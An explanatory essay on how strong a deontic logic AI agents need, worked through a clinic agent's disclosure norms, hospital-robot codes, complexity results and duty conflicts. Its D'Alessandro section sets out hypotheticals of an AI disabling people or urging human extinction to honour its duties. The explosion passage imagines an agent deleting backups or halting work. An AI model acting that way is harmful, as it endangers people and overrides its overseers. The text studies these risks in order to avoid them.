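# Deontic logic for machine ethics: how strong a logic of obligation AI agents need

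## What deontic logic is, and what makes a system weak or strong

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with obligation, permission and prohibition. It studies which statements about what must or may happen follow from which others. For example, if someone must return a friend's car by noon, they may not keep it until one o'clock (adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic*, 2006). That inference seems to depend on the word "must" and hardly at all on the fact that the borrowed item is a car. The name comes from a Greek word for what is binding.

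Islamic thinkers compared the obligatory with the necessary, and the permitted with the possible, as early as the tenth century, and European logicians did so before the fourteenth. Ernst Mally published a first symbolic system in 1926, but it had the fatal flaw that one could prove in it that whatever ought to be so is so. McNamara and Prakken, in *Introduction*, date the field as an academic discipline to a 1951 paper by Georg Henrik von Wright, and say it began as a special case of modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility.

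Machine ethics, the study of how to make software act within moral, legal or organizational rules, can use deontic logic in three ways. An engineer can specify what an agent must and may do in a notation that is less ambiguous than English. She can check the specification for contradictions, cases it leaves open and unintended consequences before the agent runs. A monitoring program can also use the logic to judge the agent's conduct while it runs. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) names autonomous vehicles, assistive robots and decision-support systems as machines that have to choose actions that comply with regulations and policies. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) cites existing work that uses deontic logics with time operators to verify ethical properties of AI systems. It also points out that deontic logics classify acts as permitted, forbidden or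 obligatory, whereas a controller that adjusts its behaviour continuously needs a numerical degree of compliance. That seems a fair objection for a car keeping its distance from other traffic, but it matters much less for an agent whose acts are discrete, such as sending a file.

Suppose, then, that a clinic lets a software agent keep its patient records, and gives it four norms (a norm being any rule that obliges, permits or forbids something):

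1. The agent must not disclose a patient's record.
2. If it does disclose a record, it must notify the patient.
3. If it does not disclose a record, it must send the patient no notice.
4. On a lawful request from the health authority, it must disclose the record.

A compliance officer could easily write this list and a new employee could follow it, but it is harder to capture in a logic. The duty to notify is what logicians call a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it can apply as a result of the agent breaking the ban on disclosure. The duty to the health authority requires what the ban forbids, and nothing in the list determines which takes precedence. The norm against needless notices also has a purpose, since patients would find false alarms about their medical files unpleasant, and a few would teach them to ignore real ones.

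Jörgensen's dilemma is an old objection to deontic logic. Logic studies how the truth of some sentences guarantees the truth of others, but an order such as "disclose nothing" is neither true nor false. The usual reply separates a norm from a statement about a norm. The clinic issues a norm when it adopts the ban, while an auditor who later reports that the clinic's rules forbid disclosure makes a statement, which is true or false. Formulas about obligation are best read as statements of this second kind, which report what a given body of rules requires. The reply does not explain how a body of rules comes to require anything, and some logicians have built systems that start from that question. Reading formulas as reports is usually enough for an agent's specification, provided that everyone keeps to one body of rules. The textbook *Logic 2* warns against writing a legal duty and a contrary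 moral duty with the same symbol, because the result looks like a contradiction when the duties come from two different sources of norms.

### Standard deontic logic

The usual starting point is standard deontic logic (SDL), also known as KD. It adds one symbol, O, read "it is obligatory that", to the ordinary logic of "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→). If A is a formula, so is OA. PA, "it is permitted that A", abbreviates ¬O¬A, so A is permitted when not-A is not obligatory. A is forbidden when O¬A holds, and optional when neither OA nor O¬A holds.

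SDL keeps all the tautologies of ordinary logic and its rule of modus ponens (from A and A → B, infer B). It adds two axioms and one rule.

- Axiom K: O(A → B) → (OA → OB). If a conditional is obligatory and its if-part is obligatory, so is its then-part.
- Axiom D: OA → ¬O¬A. A and not-A are never both obligatory.
- Necessitation: if A is a theorem, then OA is a theorem.

The rule of necessitation applies only to theorems, which are formulas that can be proved without premises. An agent's disclosure of a record last Tuesday is a fact, not a theorem, so the rule doesn't let anyone conclude that the agent was obliged to disclose it. SDL also has to leave out the formula OA → A, because agents can break rules. If every obligation were automatically met, as in Mally's system, a monitor couldn't use the logic to detect violations.

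Formulas are true or false at possible worlds, which are complete ways things could go. For each world, some worlds are acceptable, meaning that everything obligatory at the first world holds in them. OA is true at a world when A is true in all the worlds acceptable from it, and PA is true when A is true in at least one of them. The only condition SDL places on acceptability is seriality, which means that every world has at least one world acceptable from it.

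A three-world model is enough to show how the logic works. Let d stand for "the agent discloses a record" and n for "the agent notifies the patient".

| World | d | n | Acceptable from w1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | true | false | no |
| w2 | false | false | yes |
| w3 | false | true | yes |

Let w2 and w3 also be the acceptable worlds from w2 and from w3, so that the model is serial. O¬d is true at w1 because ¬d is true at both w2 and w3, the only worlds acceptable from w1. The agent does disclose a record at w1, but that doesn't affect whether O¬d is true there. The formula d ∧ O¬d is therefore true at w1, and this is how SDL represents a breach. Notice is optional at w1, since On fails because n is false at w2, and O¬n fails because n is true at w3.

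So the model captures the ban on disclosure but not the norm against needless notices. One could try to add that norm by removing w3 from the acceptable worlds, but O¬n would then be true at w1, where the agent has disclosed a record and ought to notify the patient.

Seriality makes axiom D hold. Suppose OA is true at a world. By seriality, some world is acceptable from there, and A is true in it. ¬A is therefore false in that acceptable world, so O¬A is false at the original world. Without seriality, there can be a world from which no world is acceptable. Every formula OA is true there, since there is no acceptable world where A is false, and every formula PA is false. All acts would be obligatory and none permitted, which *Logic 2* remarks is hard to make sense of.

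### The principles inside the system

K and necessitation are convenient for proofs, but they combine principles that one may want to judge separately. Together they entail the principle of inheritance (RM), which says that if A logically implies B, then OA implies OB. If A → B is a theorem, then by necessitation so is O(A → B), and K gives OA → OB. They also entail aggregation (C), which says that OA and OB together imply O(A ∧ B). Since A → (B → (A ∧ B)) is a tautology, inheritance gives OA → O(B → (A ∧ B)), and K then gives OA → (OB → O(A ∧ B)).

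K also follows from aggregation and inheritance. Given OA and O(A → B), aggregation yields O(A ∧ (A → B)). Since A ∧ (A → B) logically implies B, inheritance then yields OB, as K requires. SDL is therefore ordinary logic plus four principles: inheritance, aggregation, necessitation and the no-conflict axiom D. One can drop any of them and keep the other three. A logic that gives up inheritance, aggregation or necessitation is called non-normal, because all "normal" modal logics share these three.

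One reason to weaken a deontic logic is that people make incompatible promises, which is evidence against D, the axiom that obligations never conflict. Dropping D alone doesn't help, because inheritance and aggregation still imply that if any two duties conflict, everything is obligatory (deontic explosion). Both principles also have their own critics.

Necessitation is unusual among these principles because few logicians have cared to defend it on its merits. It makes "nothing is obligatory" a contradiction in SDL, since it is always obligatory that the agent either discloses the record or does not. Yet it seems possible for there to be no obligations at all, for instance before any rational creature existed. The course text *Deontic Logic* gives one answer, which is to read OA as "A follows from what the norms require". A logical truth follows from anything, so on this reading it is always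 obligatory. *Logic 2* adds that denying this sounds worse. If it is not obligatory that it rains or does not rain, then by the definition of P it is permitted that it neither rains nor fails to rain. The dispute seems to matter little for the clinic, because an agent cannot breach a duty to disclose or not disclose, so no monitor will ever flag a breach. If these empty duties clutter a printout, a filter can remove them.

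Models based on acceptable worlds cannot show that inheritance, aggregation or necessitation can fail while other principles hold, because every such model makes all three true. The standard tool for showing this is neighbourhood semantics, which Dana Scott and Richard Montague invented. It keeps the worlds but replaces the relation of acceptability with a list N(w) of propositions for each world w. A proposition is the set of worlds in which it is true, and OA is true at w when the set of A-worlds is on the list. The list can contain any propositions. Take the three worlds of the table again, and let N(w1) contain two sets, {w2, w3} and {w1, w2}. The first is the set of worlds without disclosure and the second is the set of worlds without notice, so O¬d and O¬n are both true at w1. But the set of worlds with neither disclosure nor notice is {w2}, which is not on the list, so O(¬d ∧ ¬n) is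 false and aggregation fails. The formula ¬d ∨ ¬n follows logically from ¬d and is true in all three worlds, but the set of all three is not on the list, so inheritance and necessitation also fail. D still holds at w1, because the list does not contain the complement of either set.

To get a principle back, one imposes a condition on the lists.

| Principle | A use of it at the clinic | Condition on N(w) |
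|---|---|---|
| No-conflict (D) | The agent never has both a duty to disclose a record and a duty not to | N(w) never contains both a set and its complement |
| Inheritance (RM) | From the duty to disclose no record at all, a duty not to disclose this record | If a set is in N(w), so is every larger set that includes it |
| Aggregation (C) | From a duty not to disclose and a duty not to notify, one duty to do neither | If two sets are in N(w), so is their overlap |
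| Necessitation | A duty to disclose or not to disclose | N(w) contains the set of all worlds |

The logic with no conditions is called E, and its only rule for O is that if A and B are provably equivalent, so are OA and OB. The older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* calls this perhaps the least controversial rule in the field. Some people reject it because they think two logically equivalent statements can differ in whether they are obligatory. But an engineer has a practical reason to keep it, since two programmers who write the same norm in equivalent ways should not end up with agents that have different duties.

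Medieval writers classed everything as exactly one of obligatory, forbidden or optional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that, given the definitions of "permitted", "forbidden" and "optional", this scheme amounts to the rule for equivalent formulas, which E already contains, together with D. It does not require inheritance, aggregation or necessitation. If the clinic only wanted to label each act and guarantee that no act has two contradictory labels, E with D would be enough.

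Another way to weaken SDL uses rankings of worlds from better to worse. Goble (2003), in *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part I*, proves that SDL corresponds to rankings that are reflexive, transitive and connected, meaning that any two worlds are comparable. Allowing any ranking at all gives a weaker logic, P, which tolerates conflicts of duty and lacks aggregation. Sven Ove Hansson's *Semantics for more plausible deontic logics* goes further and argues that to avoid SDL's paradoxes, one must stop equating the obligatory with what holds throughout some set of worlds. He starts instead from the principle that whatever is better than something permitted is itself permitted. He leaves open which kind of preference relation is the best basis, which an engineer who needs a specification may find unhelpful.

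### Two senses of "weak"

A logic can be weak in two senses. It is deductively weak if little follows from its axioms and rules, and expressively weak if its vocabulary limits what one can write down. E, P and SDL have the same formulas but differ in how much they let one infer. A logic can be weak in one sense and strong in the other, and confusing the two leads to bad repairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that when a formalization goes wrong, the fault may lie in missing vocabulary, which needs to be added, or in the principles themselves, which need to be revised.

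SDL is deductively stronger than E or P, but it is the weakest normal modal logic that has axiom D. Well-known ways to strengthen it include adding O(OA → A), roughly "it ought to be that obligations are met", and moving up to the logic KD45. *Logic 2* obtains KD45 by holding a single set of norms fixed for all worlds, whereas SDL lets the norms in force vary from world to world, as traffic laws might. SDL and KD45 differ only on formulas that have one deontic operator inside another, such as OPA. None of the clinic's four norms has that form, so the clinic would gain nothing from using KD45 instead of SDL.

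SDL has limited expressive power. It has no separate operator for conditional duties, and almost everyone in the field now accepts that combining O with the ordinary "if … then" cannot faithfully represent a contrary-to-duty norm. Dyadic logics instead use a two-place operator O(B/A), read as "given A, B is obligatory". SDL also cannot mark whose duty something is. If Amy has promised to play with Betty, and Betty has promised not to play with Amy, "it is obligatory that they play" leaves out that the duty is Amy's and that Betty has the opposite one. STIT logics partly fix this by adding an operator for "the agent sees to it that". SDL cannot express deadlines, and it cannot consistently express even ordinary advice like "you can skip the meeting, but you ought to attend". That advice becomes P¬A ∧ OA, which is a contradiction because P¬A is equivalent to ¬OA.

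SDL also cannot represent a gap in the rules, because it is a theorem of SDL that every A is obligatory, optional or forbidden. The clinic's list does not address whether the agent may tell a patient that the health authority has asked for her file. An auditor would want to record that nobody has decided the matter, which is different from recording that telling her is optional. One remedy is to add an operator for "according to this rule book", so that one can deny that the rule book settles the question either way.

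Two systems from 2026 balance vocabulary against inference in very different ways. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* starts from a base weaker than SDL, a fragment of Brian Chellas's Minimal Deontic Logic in which obligations and prohibitions apply only to atomic contents, so the language cannot express a duty to do "A or B". It adds explicit conditional norms and a rule of detachment, which derives a plain obligation from a conditional norm and the fact that its condition holds. It also adds beliefs, so that a norm can depend on what an agent takes to be the case. The resulting vocabulary is richer than SDL's in some respects and poorer in others.

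*From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale 2026) develops a much richer logic, in which an agent's obligations are the available actions that maximize expected deontic value, a combination of how desirable the outcomes are and how likely they are. It gives axioms, proves them sound and complete, and applies the logic to the Miners' Puzzle, in which a rescuer does not know which of two shafts the trapped miners are in. The clinic's agent will also face uncertainty, for instance about whether a request really comes from the health authority. But someone has to supply the values and likelihoods. Probably no one at the clinic could put a number on how bad it is to disclose a record and defend that number to a patient. A logic with more vocabulary needs more input, which is a reason to start with a weaker one even when a richer logic is available and mathematically sound.

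### When a system is enough

Whether a given logic suffices for an agent can be put as four tests.

1. One can state the norm in the language of the system.
2. One cannot derive a duty that nobody accepts.
3. One can derive the duties that the norms plainly imply.
4. The system returns an answer in the time available.

The test of whether a logic can state the norm measures its expressive power. This test is harder to apply than it looks, because a determined author can nearly always find some formula that resembles the norm. We can tell whether it is the right formula only by checking what follows from it, so this test has to be run together with the two tests about derived duties.

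Those two concern deductive strength, and they conflict, because removing a principle reduces the wanted duties a logic can derive as well as the unwanted ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example. A man has promised one friend to meet Jones and another friend not to. He is also obliged to visit Tom, and it is obligatory that if he visits Tom, he hands over a letter from Jane. Surely he ought to hand over the letter, since the conflict about Jones is unrelated. Deriving this duty requires aggregation, to combine the two obligations about Tom into one, and then inheritance, to extract the part about the letter. A logic that gives up either principle to handle the conflict about Jones can no longer derive the duty. The clinic runs the same risk. Without inheritance, the duty to disclose no records does not imply a duty not to disclose a particular patient's record, so a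 monitor that needs this implication to raise an alarm would not raise one.

"A duty that nobody accepts" also needs interpretation. Taken literally, it would rule out SDL, which derives a duty to disclose or not disclose. A workable reading counts a derived duty against a system only when it would change what the agent does or what a monitor reports about the agent. On this reading, an empty duty such as this one is acceptable, but a duty to send no notice after a leak is not.

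The time available depends on the job. A check of the specification before release can run overnight, but a verdict on a disclosure is useful only if it arrives before the file leaves the server. The size of the problem depends on the vocabulary. With five sentence letters, a world can have any of 32 combinations of true and false, and a program can check them all instantly. With forty letters, there are more than a trillion. Some procedures are more efficient than checking every combination, but this growth is still a reason to keep the language small. Operators for time add to the problem, because each world then has to be a whole course of events.

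## Writing an agent's norms in standard deontic logic and checking them

To check a rule book in SDL, an engineer first chooses the atomic statements and writes each norm as a formula. She then tests whether the formulas are consistent, derives their consequences, and looks for situations they leave open. The clinic's norm 1, the ban on disclosure, is a good example to practise on, along with two rules that SDL handles easily: the agent must log who opens which record, and it may send patients appointment reminders.

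### From sentences to formulas

Atomic statements are those whose inner structure the logic ignores. Let d stand for "the agent discloses a record", l for "the agent keeps the log" and r for "the agent sends reminders". The three norms then become O¬d, Ol and Pr. The engineer must judge how finely to divide the statements. With only the letter d, the engineer cannot state a rule about one patient's record, but using a separate letter for each of five thousand patients would make every check slower.

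She also has to write down facts that connect the statements. Let x stand for "the agent emails a record to someone outside the clinic". Such an email counts as disclosure, which she can write as x → d. But a plain formula in SDL describes only the actual world, while O concerns the acceptable worlds, so O¬x does not follow from O¬d and x → d. She needs to add O(x → d), which just makes the fact hold in every acceptable world, though it reads like a duty to make emails count as disclosures.

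SDL can express a conditional rule in two ways. Take the rule "if a patient asks for a copy of her own record, the agent must send it", where q means that she asks and c means that the agent sends it. The O can apply to the whole conditional, as in O(q → c), or only to its consequent, as in q → Oc. Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, prefer q → Oc, because one cannot derive Oc from q and O(q → c). With O(q → c), the patient could ask and it still would not follow that the agent must send the copy.

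The form q → Oc also has a weakness, which Furbach and Schon (2014) encountered in *Deontic Logic for Human Reasoning* when they formalized a psychological puzzle, the Wason selection task. In their simplified version, a card has an A or a K on one side and a 4 or a 7 on the other, and a card with an A ought to have a 4 on its back. If an A is showing, one can derive that there ought to be a 4 behind it, but if a 7 is showing, one can derive nothing about the letter, even though an A there would break the rule. In ordinary logic "if A, then 4" is equivalent to "if not 4, then not A", but an O in the then-part blocks this step. Furbach and Schon had to add a second norm by hand, that a card with a 7 ought to have a K. Anyone who writes conditional norms for a monitoring program may have to do the same.

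### Consistency, consequences and gaps

When no norm has one deontic operator inside another, consistency can be tested with ordinary propositional logic. The duties are consistent if some assignment of true and false makes all the formulas under an O true together. Here those formulas are ¬d, l and x → d. For each permission, there must also be an assignment that makes the permitted formula true along with all the duties' formulas. Making d and x false and l and r true passes both parts of the test.

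Suppose a manager adds a rule that the agent may email records to a patient's insurer, which the engineer writes as Px. Px requires an acceptable world where x is true. By x → d, d is also true in that world, but O¬d requires d to be false in every acceptable world. The rules are therefore inconsistent, though each looks harmless in a staff handbook and two different people probably wrote them. The clinic's norm 4 also causes a conflict as soon as a lawful request arrives.

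A set of norms that passes its checks before release can still become inconsistent later, when the agent combines it with reports about the world. In *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) consider an agent that must settle ethical problems using what many other agents tell it, and they regard inconsistency there as practically certain.

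The engineer can use the same test to check whether a formula F follows from a set of norms, which it does if adding ¬F makes the set inconsistent. Adding Px has just produced an inconsistency, and Px is equivalent to ¬O¬x, so O¬x, the duty not to email records outside the clinic, follows from the original list. Furbach and Schon's paper with Stolzenburg uses this method to find redundant norms. If the clinic later adopts a separate ban on emailing records, the test will show that the ban adds nothing. The redundancy does no harm by itself, but someone might later delete the ban and wrongly believe that this lifts the duty. Every set of norms has infinitely many consequences, so the engineer has to decide which ones to check.

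Checking what follows from the list can also reveal gaps, even though SDL has no formula that states a gap. Let t stand for "the agent tells the patient that the health authority asked for her file". None of Ot, O¬t and Pt follows from the list, so the list doesn't settle whether the agent must, must not or may tell her.

A list made up only of duties never implies that an act is permitted without also implying that it is obligatory. Suppose PA follows from such a list. Then the list is inconsistent with O¬A, so the contents of the duties are inconsistent with ¬A. They therefore entail A, and OA follows from the list as well. This is why the clinic had to write Pr down separately.

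How much this matters depends on what the agent does when it can't prove an action either permissible or forbidden. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, propose that robots perform only actions that can be proved permissible, and that they stop and consult people when automated methods can't settle the question. Under this policy, an agent with a list of duties and no permissions would have to ask a person before doing anything beyond its duties, such as sending a reminder. An agent that may do anything not provably forbidden could tell the patient about the authority's request, and perhaps spoil an investigation. Neither policy follows from SDL, so the clinic has to choose one.

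### Two hospital robots and four codes

Bringsjord and colleagues illustrate their method with an intensive care unit in 2020, which was then in the future. Robot R1 looks after a patient on life support who should gradually come off it as she recovers. Robot R2 looks after a patient in severe pain who needs a very expensive drug. R1 could end life support without authorization to obtain organs for five people on waiting lists. R2 could delay the drug to save the hospital money.

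There are four candidate codes. J is a harsh utilitarian code and J∗ extends it to the second robot, while G is closer to common sense and G∗ extends it in the same way. (The original letter for G is O, which is confusing beside the operator.)

| Code | What it requires | Does the best outcome follow? |
|---|---|---|
| J | R1 ends life support | No |
| J∗ | As J, and R2 delays the drug | No |
| G | R2 does not delay the drug | No |
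| G∗ | As G, and R1 does not end life support | Yes |

The best outcome is that neither robot does its bad act. Delaying the drug alone is bad, ending life support alone is worse, and doing both is worst. G fails because it requires nothing of R1, so a robot could comply with it fully while the patient on life support dies.

The original proof used a strong logic, Murakami's axiomatization of John Horty's theory of what agents ought to do. It has operators for "this agent sees to it that" and "this agent ought to see to it that". The team had implemented it in 2005 in Athena, their own proof system. They also had to assume that if a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that something happens, then it does make that thing happen. They call such doubled obligations "stringent". With this assumption, the proof can derive what the robots do from the code, and the outcome from what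 they do.

The prover works on the formulas, which can differ from the English beside them. In the paper's English gloss on J∗, R1 has the duty to delay the drug, but in the formula R2 has it. No proof would expose this mistake, though a careful reader can spot it.

Furbach and colleagues re-encoded the case in SDL. Let s stand for "R1 stops life support", w for "R2 withholds the drug for a time" and b for "the best outcome occurs". G∗ yields O¬s and, through G, O¬w. The rule about outcomes is ¬s ∧ ¬w → b. Like the clinic's fact about emails, it has to hold in the acceptable worlds, so they added O(¬s ∧ ¬w → b). They tested G∗ by checking whether P¬b is consistent with these formulas. It is not, because neither bad act occurs in any acceptable world, so the best outcome occurs in all of them. For the other three codes, P¬b is consistent. The weak logic gives the same four answers as the strong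 one.

The proof uses aggregation and inheritance, so it would fail in the logic E, which has neither. It doesn't use axiom D, but D matters for the consistency test, which has to come first. An engineer who adopted J and G∗ together could also "prove" the best outcome, because the two codes contradict each other in SDL and everything follows from a contradiction.

To prove the formulas, they translated them into ALC, a description logic, which is a language for describing classes of things and the relations between them. Worlds become individuals, and acceptability becomes a relation r between them. OA becomes "everything r-related to this is an A", and PA becomes "something r-related to this is an A". Seriality becomes the statement that every individual has something r-related to it. The theorem prover Hyper took 0.048 seconds on the G∗ test, or about 2.6 seconds including a further translation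 into its input format. Pellet, an existing description-logic reasoner, took about 2.5 seconds. Standard software can therefore do the job, but the example has only two robots and two acts, so these times are little guide to how long a large rule book would take.

The re-encoding works because no code contains an obligation about an obligation, so a single O in front of the outcome rule extends it to every relevant world. If the codes had nested operators, the rule would also have to hold in worlds acceptable from acceptable worlds, and so on, which would take infinitely many formulas. ALC is neater because it lets one state a rule once for all individuals. The team also tried this version and got the same result.

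The re-encoding lost two things. SDL cannot mark whose duty something is, so R1's duty looks the same as someone else's duty to stop R1. The SDL proof also establishes only Ob, that the best outcome ought to occur, whereas the Athena proof establishes b itself, using the assumption that robots meet their stringent obligations. I would put little weight on this second difference, since a hospital would want evidence for that very assumption. Furbach and colleagues defend their use of SDL by citing a claim that the two logics are not essentially different. That claim seems too strong. The absence of nesting better explains why the replacement worked here.

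### What a check costs

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of such checks by how the time or memory needed in the worst case grows with the length of the formulas. The basic problem, satisfiability, is to decide whether a formula is true at some world of some model. It belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate, such as a small model, that a program can verify quickly. It belongs to PSPACE if a program can solve it with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. "Complete" means the problem is among the hardest in its class. PSPACE-complete problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones, though nobody has proved this.

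Ladner established in 1977 that satisfiability is PSPACE-complete for several modal logics, including KD, according to *Complexity results for modal logic with recursion via translations and tableaux* (2023). Adding axiom 5 makes the logic stronger but the problem easier. Halpern and Rêgo showed in *Characterizing the NP-PSPACE Gap in the Satisfiability Problem for Modal Logic* that satisfiability becomes NP-complete with this axiom, a result that covers KD45. In deontic terms, axiom 5 (¬OA → O¬OA) means that if A is not obligatory, then it ought to be that A is not obligatory. The same gap appears when checking what follows from a rule book. *The Completeness Problem for Modal Logic* (2016) lists provability as PSPACE-complete for KD and coNP-complete with axiom 5, where coNP means that "no" answers have short certificates.

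The reason is the size of the models. In KD, each acceptable world can have acceptable worlds of its own, and so on. A fairly short formula with thirty layers of operators can force the number of worlds to double at each layer, producing over a billion worlds. A program can explore this tree one branch at a time, so it needs little memory but may need a great deal of time. In KD45, all reachable worlds share the same set of acceptable worlds, so there is only one layer, and the model needs only about as many worlds as the formula has operators.

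Satisfiability is also easier to decide in some logics weaker than KD, such as E, where it is NP-complete. For each pair of formulas where one is obligatory and the other isn't, a certificate must contain a world where the two differ in truth value. A formula of length n has at most about n² such pairs, and the same world separates a pair wherever in the nesting it occurs, so the certificate stays small. The argument still works if one adds inheritance, necessitation or D. It fails with aggregation, because one must then consider combinations of duties, whose number grows exponentially. In the worst case, satisfiability is therefore harder to decide in KD than in some weaker and some stronger logics.

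The clinic's rule book is flat, meaning that it has no nested operators, so a KD45 checker will give the correct answers for SDL. The check is still NP-complete, as it is in ordinary propositional logic, but modern programs handle many such problems well.

Nested formulas become hard to check again when there are several operators, for instance one for the law and one for the clinic's own rules. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2015), where the operators represent what different agents believe, gives satisfiability in KD45 as PSPACE-complete for two or more agents. Adding common knowledge, an operator that covers any number of nested layers, makes it EXPTIME-complete, which is probably harder still. Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledged that expressive power trades off against speed, but they guessed that a robot's code and background facts would total no more than four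 million formulas, and thought that provers could already handle that many in a known domain.

### When obligations about obligations matter

Most rules for agents are about acts, such as disclosing a record or stopping a drug, not other rules. For these rules, axioms like 5 don't change any conclusion about what the agent must do.

Nesting does matter when one body makes rules for another. Suppose a regulator requires the clinic to forbid disclosure. One could write this as OO¬d, but that uses the same symbol for the regulator's rules and the clinic's. It is usually simpler to let f stand for "the clinic's rules forbid disclosure" and write the regulator's demand as Of. If the clinic also wants its agent to obey the ban once it exists, it can add f → O¬d. These formulas contain no nested operators, and they treat making a rule as an act like any other, as an inspector would. The method becomes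 clumsy when authority passes through many levels, as when a ministry empowers a regulator to empower hospitals to grant exceptions. A logic with separate, nested operators may then be worth the added complexity. The stringent obligations of the hospital robots are a different case, because the nesting there comes from the proof's assumption about conduct, not from the codes.

### A consistent code can still be a bad one

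J∗ requires one robot to kill a patient and the other to leave a patient in pain, but it passes the consistency test because the two duties are compatible. The method rejected it only because people had ranked the outcomes beforehand. If they had labelled the deaths "best", the same proof would have selected J∗. A consistency check in SDL shows only whether the rules are consistent with one another. Some philosophers find a different test in Kant, and *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005) describes how a machine might use it to classify an act as forbidden, permissible or obligatory by checking whether the maxim behind it is consistent. That would be a test of the act's morality, and a controversial one.

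D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that deontology, the family of moral theories based on duties and permissions, is less safe than it looks as a source of better rules. It looks promising because many versions contain strong duties not to harm people and logicians have already done much of the formal work. On his account, an AI is morally aligned only if its rules have a good claim to being called moral, can rate almost any act in any situation, and largely guide what it does. It is safe if it does not unduly harm or endanger people. An abusive chatbot that only a few thick-skinned researchers can reach is safe without being moral, and a system could follow a respectable moral theory and still sacrifice people.

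Searching for gaps helps check that the rules meet the demand to rate almost any act. If an agent has four options and its rules rate only two, it can ignore the rules and choose on some other basis, or it can take the better of the two rated options. D'Alessandro points out that an unrated option may be much better.

His main example is an argument that having children is impermissible. The argument starts from a moderate form of deontology, on which reasons against harming are much stronger than reasons for benefiting. Having a child causes someone to exist who will feel both pain and pleasure. Causing pain is a kind of harming, and causing pleasure is a kind of benefiting. A harmful act is impermissible unless its benefits are dramatically greater than its harms, and for a typical life they are not.

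An AI that accepted this conclusion would not necessarily endanger humanity. Many deontologists hold that duties restrict each agent's own acts, so it wouldn't simply kill people to stop them from having children. But D'Alessandro notes that such duties may also cover one's own future acts. If the AI expected people to use it to create vast numbers of new minds, it might disable them first to avoid violating its own duty. Or it might try to persuade a few powerful leaders that humanity should die out, which seems compatible with most versions of deontology. He finds other problems in theories that give no weight to the number of victims. One such theory would choose between extinction and the loss of half the population by tossing a weighted coin, with a one-in-three chance of extinction.

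This argument is about what could happen, and several of its steps are open to doubt. The AI has to accept a contested premise about harms and benefits, take a particular view of its future acts, and have the power to act on its conclusions. A human who reached such a conclusion would probably take it as evidence against the theory, but D'Alessandro worries that we can't rely on an AI to do the same. He doesn't claim that every set of moral rules is dangerous, or that moral rules are useless for more limited systems. The clinic's agent couldn't end humanity, but a set of individually plausible premises can be consistent and still entail something that none of its supporters would accept. The engineer will discover this only if she thinks to check for that consequence.

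One could add absolute safety rules that override everything else. *Absolutist AI* (2023), which predates D'Alessandro's article, argues that absolute constraints would help with alignment, with keeping an AI open to correction and with safe deployment, even if they solve none of these problems completely. D'Alessandro objects that almost every act has some chance of causing serious harm, so a ban on any risk would leave the AI unable to act. In the clinic, for example, it could not send any email, because the email might go to the wrong address. A ban only above some threshold of risk would be arbitrary, and would give the AI no reason to choose the less harmful of two forbidden acts when it has to do one of them. The safety rules may also forbid the only way to fulfil one of the original duties.

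D'Alessandro's article doesn't seem to have drawn a direct published reply. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) agrees with him that ethical behaviour and safety are different. In its example, an agent on a bridge can rescue a drowning person only at the risk of pushing someone else off. The rescue might be morally required, but hardly anyone would call it safe. The paper proposes an agent that learns how to prioritise its reasons, so its teachers can put safety constraints above most other duties. They can also teach it reasons that override some of those constraints, which puts the responsibility back on whoever decides the order of priority.

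## When duties conflict: which principle to give up

Two of the clinic's norms conflict whenever the health authority lawfully requests a record. Norm 1, O¬d, forbids disclosure. Norm 4, a → Od, requires it when a is true, where a stands for "the health authority has lawfully requested the record". On most days a is false and the norms are consistent. When a request comes in, a and norm 4 imply Od. By axiom D, Od implies ¬O¬d, which contradicts norm 1. SDL contains ordinary logic, in which a contradiction implies every formula. The agent could therefore prove that it must delete the clinic's backups, that it must not delete them, and that the authority made no lawful request.

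Axiom D is the obvious candidate to give up, since it rules out conflicts between duties, and written rules plainly contain them. Wright's *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines* describes a state that requires drivers to stop at stop signs and forbids them to stop in front of military bases, where a local agency then puts up a stop sign in front of a base.

Philosophers dispute whether moral duties can conflict in the same way. Brink (1994) argues in *Moral conflict and its structure* that they cannot, because in an insoluble conflict one's only all-things-considered obligation is to do one thing or the other. Some people think a logic should not take sides between moral theories. Nair (2021) rejects this "neutrality thesis" in *Deontic Logic and Ethics* because he sees logic as a very abstract theory of reality, which must be tested against moral arguments as well as other evidence.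 An engineer can leave the dispute open because her formulas represent what the clinic's rules require, and people can write conflicting rules even if moral duties never conflict.

### Deontic explosion

Removing D stops Od and O¬d from contradicting each other, but the conflict still causes a problem for the agent. Let k stand for "the agent deletes the backups".

1. Od (from norm 4 and the request)
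2. O¬d (norm 1)
3. O(d ∧ ¬d) (from lines 1 and 2, by aggregation)
4. (d ∧ ¬d) → k (a tautology, because its if-part is never true)
5. O(d ∧ ¬d) → Ok (from line 4, by inheritance)
6. Ok (from lines 3 and 5, by modus ponens)

The derivation works for any k, so one conflict makes every act obligatory. It also makes every omission obligatory, since ¬k can replace k.

Strictly speaking, no act would then be permitted, because PA ("A is permitted") means that not-A is not obligatory, and here not-A is obligatory for every A. Peterson (2020), in *How to Act?*, warns instead that artificial agents would be allowed to do anything. An agent's behavior would depend on how it uses the logic. An agent that performs only acts it can prove permissible would stop work as soon as the request arrived. One that carries out whatever it can prove obligatory might delete the backups.

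An engineer who tests a logic only for the full explosion would miss milder ones. *Tolerating Deontic Conflicts by Adaptively Restricting Inheritance* (Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus, 2012) discusses several. In one, a conflict implies that for every act, either the act or its omission is obligatory. A conflict over one patient's record would then mean that sending appointment reminders is no longer optional, though the logic would not determine whether the agent must send them or must not.

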